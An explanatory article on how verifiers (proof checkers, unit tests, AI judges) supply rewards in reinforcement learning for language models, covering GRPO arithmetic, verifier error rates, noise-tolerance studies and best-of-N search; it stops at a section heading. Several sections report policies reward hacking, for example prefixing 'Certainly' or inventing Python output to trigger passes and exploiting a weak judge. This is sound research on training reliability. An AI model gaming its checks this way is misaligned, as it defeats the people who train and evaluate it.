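# Proof Checkers, Software Tests, Research Evidence and Human Judgement as Feedback for AI Reasoning

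## What a verifier does in a learning loop

In AI training, a verifier is anything that gives a verdict or a score on an attempt at a task. It can be a program, such as a proof checker or a software test suite, a person, or an AI model that grades the work of other models. Verifiers matter because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn to reason partly by trial and error. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

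Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because training treats it as a rule for producing attempts. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes RLVR as a short cycle: sample several answers to several questions, move the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. The algorithm relies entirely on the verifier's verdict to identify correct answers, and that verdict can be wrong.

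### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run that used 32 questions at each step. The policy wrote 16 attempts at each question, or 512 per step, and late in the run a single attempt could reach 65,536 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). For mathematics, a program looked for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, and compared it with the known answer. For programming contests, the checker compiled the code and ran it on test cases. The policy received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself.

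The next job is to turn verdicts into a change to the policy. A raw pass is a poor guide, because a pass on a question that the policy nearly always gets right is hardly news. Training methods therefore compare each reward with a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the other attempts at the same question:

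advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts and 2 of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then raises the probability of the passing attempts and lowers that of the failing ones, in proportion to their advantages. To keep the change small, a clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy.

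In the basic version of the rule, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. An unnecessary step in a passing attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and only comparison across many attempts can distinguish the two. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual steps, which requires a verifier that can score them.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass/fail rewards, leaving the two brakes aside, the whole update equals the group's standard deviation times (s₊ − s₋). Here s₊ is the average direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the passing attempts more likely, and s₋ is the same average over the failing attempts. In the example, the update is (2 × 1.73 × s₊ − 6 × 0.58 × s₋) / 8 = 0.433 × (s₊ − s₋). With k passes among G attempts, the standard deviation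 is √(k(G − k)) / G, so it measures how much the verdicts disagree.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, and implementations commonly add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The policy learns nothing about the task from such a group, however good or bad the attempts were. Unanimous groups are common. If the policy passes with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a question the policy solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight are unanimous.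 Across the 215,608 problems of a mathematics dataset called Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used variant of the rule that discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with mixed verdicts.

A verifier helps with training only when it distinguishes between attempts. If it passes every attempt or fails every attempt, it does not help.

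### False acceptance and false rejection

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the verdicts are right. A bad answer among the two passing attempts still gets +1.73, and a good answer among the six failing attempts still gets −0.58, which makes the policy a little less likely to produce that good answer again.

Both mistakes are judged against the intended goal, which is what the people who set the task want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A false acceptance is a pass for an attempt that doesn't meet this goal, and a false rejection is a fail for an attempt that does. Most papers call these "false positives" and "false negatives", but *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) treats "unmet" as the positive finding, so a false positive there is good work that the verifier wrongly failed.

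*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea in terms of an ideal verifier that always returns the right reward. Training uses a cheaper substitute because the ideal verifier is too expensive or cannot exist, and an error is any case where the two disagree. Somebody still has to decide what the ideal verifier would reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the standard hard case, a correct final answer that rests on faulty steps. Passing that attempt is right if the goal is correct answers, but it is a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning.

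### Verdict error and specification gap

A verifier checks whether an attempt meets a definite criterion, such as proving a given formal statement or passing a set of tests. It can fall short in two separate ways. It makes a verdict error when it accepts an attempt that does not meet the criterion or rejects one that does. Even when every verdict is correct, there may be a specification gap, which is a difference between the criterion and the intended goal.

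The remedies differ too, because a better judge repairs only the verdict errors, as Gupta and Joshi point out for AI judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this distinction in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy on the verdicts of one AI judge, which graded answers against a written list of criteria. To find verdict errors, they had three stronger judges grade the same answers against the same list and looked for disagreements. To find the specification gap, they asked strong judges to compare answers without the list and checked whether the preferences still matched.

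Even a simple programming request can be ambiguous, such as one for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers (the middle value once the list is in order). According to Python's documentation, the *statistics* module's median function averages the two middle values when the list has an even length, so 1, 3, 5, 7 gives 4, but separate functions return the lower or the upper value. For an empty list, it raises an error. Invent with Python, a site of programming exercises, asks for None instead, though the sentence that says so names a different function, mode(), apparently by mistake. Whoever builds a verifier has to pick one reading, and the person who made the request may have meant another.

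Sometimes the written request is wrong. OpenAI's HumanEval is a collection of small programming tasks, each with a prompt and a set of tests. The prompt for one task, which is to compute a median, gives 15.0 as the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20. The correct median is 8, halfway between the middle values 6 and 10, as a transcript on the site panoptes-eval shows. A verifier that used the prompt's example as its criterion would reject every correct function, even though it applied that criterion correctly each time.

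A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks definitions, statements and proofs that people or models write in a formal language. *CLEVER* (2025) adapts 161 of HumanEval's 164 tasks to Lean. Each task has a description in ordinary English, a formal specification and a theorem that the code meets the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, explains that the word "sorry" in the files marks each blank the model must fill. For a function that computes the median, a specification might require that at least half the entries are no larger than the result and at least half are no smaller. A valid proof would establish this for every non-empty list, which no amount of testing could do. But for the list 1, 3, 5, 7, the results 3, 5 and 3.2 all meet the condition too. A function that always returns the lower middle value therefore satisfies the theorem,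 and the user gets 3 where they expected 4. The verdict is correct, but the specification is too loose. The verdict itself would be wrong only if the proof-checking software had a fault, for instance in the kernel, the small part that makes the final decision.

**Unit tests** run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Under the common scoring rule that Lambert describes, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit. The Python documentation's examples for the median can serve as tests: 1, 3, 5 should give 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 should give 4. A pass establishes that the function returned those two values on that run. A function that doesn't sort the list passes both tests because both lists are already in order. Adding a test with 5, 1, 3 would expose the error. Verdict errors can also occur, for example when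 an overloaded machine cuts off a correct function at the time limit and reports a failure.

If the person also wants the function to be fast, they can run an experiment that times it against an existing one over many random lists and many repetitions. A pass shows that, on this machine and for lists like these, the new function was faster by more than chance would easily explain. It doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a function that returns 0 for every list would also pass. The result is also less reliable than a proof checker's, because timings vary and a lucky run can lead to a wrong conclusion even when nobody has made a mistake.

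Suppose a programmer reads the code and judges it clear. That establishes that one reader found it clear on one reading. If that is the whole criterion, a verdict error is barely possible, and nearly everything that can go wrong belongs to the specification gap. For example, the colleagues who maintain the code may find it baffling. Suppose instead that the criterion is an item from a rubric, a written list of points to grade one by one, such as "a comment explains what happens with an empty list". A reader who ticks that item when there is no such comment has made a verdict error. Whether a failure is a verdict error or belongs to the specification gap therefore depends partly on how precise the criterion is.

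A function could pass all four checks and still do harm. Invent with Python suggests using Python's built-in sort() method, which reorders the original list. A user who calls the function to get one number may find afterwards that their data are in a different order.

### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Historically, the reader's opinion came first. From about 2022, the standard training method for chatbots, which OpenAI's InstructGPT pioneered, relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on those predictions. This method suits requests that have no answer key, such as "explain opportunity cost".

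Mathematics and code have something like an answer key, and several groups used it in 2022 and 2023 to train models on reasoning. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) later named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept the objective of preference training but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics, plus instructions with constraints that a program can check. The smallest model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding the reward model's scores to the verification reward made the results noisier.

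The team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. Lambert explains that "verifiable" fits better because a test suite can check a program even when many programs would be correct and nobody has written a reference solution. Checking answers this way also makes the method cheap to run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that it removes the need to collect human comparisons and train a reward model.

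OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind, and *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models in training learn to exploit them. The final R1 still needed reward models for general requests, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, to limit this exploitation.

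Since then, developers have applied the same training loop to tasks with no answer key. *Writing-Zero* (2025) was an early extension to writing. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the form that has spread through medicine, science and instruction following. Each prompt has its own rubric, an AI judge marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. GRPO then uses this reward the same way it would use a test suite's result.

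## How errors in the reward change what is learned

The harm a verifier's mistakes do in training depends partly on how often they happen, but more on whether the policy can influence when they happen.

The probability of a random error depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the question or the attempt, such as the format of the answer or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce attempts with or without such a property, which makes the error more or less common. The dangerous systematic errors are exploitable ones, which are false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger.

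### Random errors

Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the probability that a wrong attempt passes, and b the false-rejection rate, the probability that a right attempt fails. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, right attempts earn 1 − b on average and wrong attempts earn a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes right and wrong attempts equally often.

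With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right attempts pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so J is 0.7. Even with this verifier, most of the attempts that pass can be wrong. Suppose the policy solves a question 5% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 40 of those pass, while 950 are wrong and 95 of those pass. Wrong attempts therefore make up 70% of the passes. Training still moves in the right direction because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which here is about 0.135. Right attempts average 0.8, far above that, and wrong attempts average 0.1, slightly below it.

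Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. In a large group, the expected advantage of a right attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Let p be the probability that the policy gets a question wrong. In the simplest version of their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

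where η is the learning rate. As long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong attempts die out. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the policy only drifts by chance. When J is below zero, wrong attempts pass more often than right ones, and training makes the policy steadily worse.

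The paper's title refers to a further prediction that, for any J above zero, training should reach the same final policy and noise should change only how fast it does so. At J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as without noise.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, using about 10,000 Python tasks. They ran each attempt against real tests, then flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. The table shows how many of 594 held-out tasks the trained model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

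| J | False acceptance (a) | False rejection (b) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The boundary at zero is clear, because even a slightly misleading verifier destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The evidence that noisy and clean runs end at the same point is weaker. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the noisy runs would have finished. Even if they would eventually catch up, slower learning gives a worse model when the training budget is fixed.

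They had also switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With the penalty on, their equations have a resting point where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise moves that point, so extra training may not close the gap.

False acceptances did more damage than false rejections in the two runs at J = 0.3, which differ by 1.4 points. The equation can account for this through σ. For a question that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, passes are rare if the only errors are false rejections, so σ is 0.19 and J / σ is 1.56. If the only errors are false acceptances, passes are common, so σ is 0.44 and J / σ is 0.68. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight, because when passes are as rare as in the first case, every answer fails in most groups. Rad and colleagues instead cite their formula for the last stage of training, but in that formula mistakes disappear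 faster when there are no false rejections, which implies that false rejections do more damage.

Real verifiers vary a lot in J. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based answer checker, and 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language model doing the same job. Using these rates as a and b gives a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Both values are well above zero, so training with either verifier should eventually produce a good policy if the verifier's errors are random.

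### Errors that depend on the attempt

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when the errors are not random. To plant faults in a perfect verifier and measure their effect, they needed a task with known answers, so they used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps each, with 64 questions per step and four attempts at each question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

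Some of the planted faults flipped the reward at random. Others failed correct answers written in a certain format, passed wrong answers that were close to the correct number, or passed every attempt that contained a chosen trigger word. The table gives the share of new questions that each trained model answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
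| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Half of wrong attempts pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Half of right attempts fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Right answers fail if they use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the truth pass | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Anything containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
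| Anything containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false rejections mostly delay learning, because the policy first unlearns whatever triggers them and then learns normally. In one experiment, the verifier failed every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved.

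A plateau has a different cause. When near misses passed, almost every attempt was passing by about step 50. Attempts in the same group then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled with the policy only approximately right. When "Certainly" earned a reward, the policy put the word in front of otherwise ordinary working and then had little reason to get better at arithmetic. It kept the ability to do the arithmetic, since this version of Qwen still solved 90.0% of the questions when given 16 tries at each, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

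The "python" trigger caused a collapse because the policy began writing Python code instead of just inserting the word. Nothing executed the code, and the policy made up its output. The verifier passed these attempts, so training reinforced this behaviour even though it produced wrong answers.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the attempts containing it. In the earlier group of eight attempts, two of which were right, the true advantage is +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong attempts has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

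They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

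A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. The policy trained with the trigger "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. When the conditional advantage is positive, the policy levels off, because the habit that spreads is at least compatible with right answers. This happens even with rare triggers, because the phrase becomes more common as right answers do. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to fade before training can amplify it, and the policy learns almost normally.

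The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of these results. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's early attempts, so the verifier can have passed at most about 15% of the wrong ones. J was therefore about 0.85 or higher, and the theory of random errors would predict nearly normal learning, but the policy was almost always wrong by the end. OLMo reached 87.4% with the verifier that passed half of all wrong attempts at random, even though that verifier's J was only 0.5.

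A verifier's error rate depends on the policy it is checking, so it can change as training changes the policy. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct number. The verifier then made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy learned to aim too high or too low. In another comparison, they used a model that had already been through instruction training. It never wrote "python", so the verifier fault involving that word, which had ruined the other two models, had no effect.

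The damage also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited it. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to make learning slow down instead of plateauing, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy still kept producing the trigger.

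These are artificial faults in a narrow task, although a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model behaved the same way over a shorter run. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their 58 studies, which include verifiers with naturally occurring flaws, such as AI judges that can be fooled by stock phrases. In their view, whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

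### The dispute over noise tolerance

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, the model produced a group of answers, and the researchers randomly decided whether to swap passes and fails for the whole group. Late in training, runs with no swaps scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. Runs with up to 20% of groups swapped scored within one percentage point of that, and runs with 30% swapped scored within about two. At 40% and above, scores dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few problems and runs. At 20%, the 95% interval ranges from 2.9 points worse than training with no swaps to 1.8 points better.

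Inverting the rewards of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses each advantage A without changing its size, so with inversion probability q the average is (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A. At q = 0.2, the policy gets the correct update at 60% strength on average. Inverting the rewards of single attempts does more harm because it scrambles the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, single inversions gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

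Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. A 30-billion-parameter judge was good enough to train a policy that peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores rose. The policy seems to have exploited an error in the smaller judge, although the researchers don't claim to have identified one.

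Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys in mathematics. Earlier researchers had published a set of supposedly wrong answers, collected from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used it to train that same model. Zhu and Kang found that eight of the first 20 answers they sampled from this set were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some right answers were in an unexpected form. After removing 16.4% of the set, they trained the model on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained with correct answers, and did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

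The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five improved training algorithms failed to repair it. One of them corrects for known error rates, and it failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates.

Ordinary human error can do similar damage. In a sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 372 needed correction. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

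Gupta and Joshi point out that the two sides are discussing different kinds of error. Random flips in the reward tend to average out when they are redrawn. A wrong answer key repeats the same errors every time, and if its entries are the mistakes the model already tends to make, the model can match them easily. Zhu and Kang's policy earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one.

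When a question has one correct answer and the key gives a different one, the verifier rejects every correct attempt, so b = 1 and J = −a. A key with 10% wrong entries is therefore a perfect verifier on 90% of questions and a misleading one on the other 10%, a difference hidden by a low average error rate.

The effect of reward errors depends on the model as well as the type of error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, against 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed at 30%, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning. The survey also cites El Mansouri and colleagues, who found that random flips lowered scores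 by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a penalty for moving away from the reference copy and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

A similar difference appears with rubric rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used the same weak judge to train two sizes of Qwen3 on medical questions. On the hard questions, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on its starting score, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell well below its own. No one has a formula that predicts such differences, so the error tolerance measured on one model is a poor guide to another's.

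### When random rewards raise scores

If the verifier passes answers at random, J is zero and the policy should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

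Researchers have offered three explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, because the limit it sets is proportional. At a typical setting of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the rule applies, but a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Random rewards push in both directions equally, and clipping then favours whatever the model was already likely to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of computer code. Strengthening this habit raises the score if the habit goes with right answers. (In the decimal sums, a code-writing habit went with wrong answers, and rewarding it was ruinous.)

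*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports large gains without clipping, but it rewarded format and length, which can carry some information about quality. Its result therefore provides little evidence about purely random rewards.

A rival explanation is memorization. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Qwen had evidently seen much of the test before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where training seems to activate recall of memorized answers. However, it counts a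 question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right during training, which assumes part of its conclusion.

The remaining explanation is that a strong model improves when its answers become less varied. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's entropy, or how spread out its choices are. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, narrowing its choices helps even though it has learned nothing new. Such an effect can be large even without training. On Egashira and colleagues' task, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 20.6% to 53.3% when they sampled its answers less randomly. This explanation also fits gains reported outside the Qwen family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model too, but only on two types of task.

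These explanations can all be partly true, but the experiments differ too much in prompts, clipping and models to establish how much each contributes. Zhu and Kang's cleaned-up data do not settle this either, because they concern wrong answer keys, not random rewards.

The dispute matters for any RLVR result, because a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the verdicts. A gain from a change of prompt can be mistaken for learning. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized ones and found discrepancies, which can make the gains from training look larger than they are.

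A convincing study would include one run with random rewards and another that rewards only the format, to show how much correct verdicts add. It would use more than one family of models and a benchmark newer than all of them. It would also report success over both one attempt and many. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, but fell up to 6.1 points behind when each had several.

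Research on verifier errors is vulnerable to the same problem. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long tasks where a model acts as an agent, so the evidence there comes only from audits of the verifiers.

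## Searching through many attempts with a checker that errs

A verifier can improve a model's answers without further training. The system samples many attempts at the same question and submits one that passes. Researchers call this resampling or best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts. The result depends on what share of the model's passing attempts are right.

From here on, let p be the probability that an attempt is right, with a and b still the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Right attempts that pass make up a share p(1 − b) of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − p)a. Therefore

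share of passes that are right = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

The table works out three cases for a checker that never rejects a right attempt, so b = 0.

| p | a | Share of passes that are right | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 999 |

The checker is equally good in the first two rows. About one in a hundred of the answers it accepts on the easy question are wrong, compared with ten out of eleven on the hard question. On the hard question, it accepts an answer about eleven times sooner than a perfect checker would, so the search appears to have succeeded quickly.

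The reason is clearer from the ratio of right to wrong attempts among those that pass, which is p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/a. When p is small, a must be much smaller for nearly all the passes to be right. If p is 0.001, for example, 99% of the passes are right only if a is at most about one in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to published research findings when few of the hypotheses that scientists test are true.

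False rejections matter much less here. If the checker in the last row also rejected half of all correct attempts, 99.8% of the attempts it passed would still be correct, though the search would take twice as long. False rejections do matter when there are few attempts to choose from. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with imperfect tests. An AI agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs with one attempt each. When an AI judge had to approve each fix before the agent could submit it, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

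Very low false-acceptance rates are hard to confirm by testing. If a checker rejects every one of n wrong attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate, a, is about 3/n. A thousand correct rejections are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.003, and confirming a rate of one in a million takes about three million wrong attempts of the kind the search will produce. Confidence in a proof assistant rests mainly on the design of its kernel, which is one reason proof assistants suit hard problems.

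### Why more samples cannot fix a bad checker

More sampling makes it likelier that at least one attempt is right, a probability that researchers call coverage. It doesn't change the share of passes that are right. Iyengar proves that if the system submits a random passing attempt out of N, then

probability of submitting a right answer = (share of passes that are right) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

where s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a is the probability that an attempt passes. The part in square brackets is the chance that anything passes at all. It approaches 1 as N grows, and success then stops at the share of passes that are right. For the hard question with a = 0.01, the numbers are:

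| Attempts (N) | At least one is right | The system submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

This checker is practically as good as a perfect one with ten attempts, but with a thousand, most of the right answers the policy finds go unused.

A similar gap appears in practice. Iyengar reports that an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 98% coverage on 128 competition problems with thousands of attempts at each, but submitting its most common answer to each problem succeeded only about 43% of the time. The model was right on 27% of attempts overall, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage after ten attempts was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Long searches are mostly spent on problems like these, where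 p is tiny and false acceptances do the most damage.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown the ceiling with unit tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them with a much larger hidden test suite. One program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

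Passing programs from weaker models failed the larger test suite more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a right program earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and submitting nothing scores 0. It was five or fewer for all four models they analysed, even with computing treated as free. Models pass easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

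A better model raises p, but it can also raise a. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. These findings are consistent with those of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passes that are wrong, which depends on p as well as a. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's two rates, 88% of the weak model's passes would be right and 97% of the strong model's. But on tasks that the strong model solves only 1% of the time, just 3% of its passes would be right if a stayed at 31%.

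Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of these rates, (1 − b)/a, fell slightly, so the extra calls didn't help. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and using nine calls raised the success rate with 64 attempts per question by 4.8 percentage points.

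### The error curve near zero false acceptances

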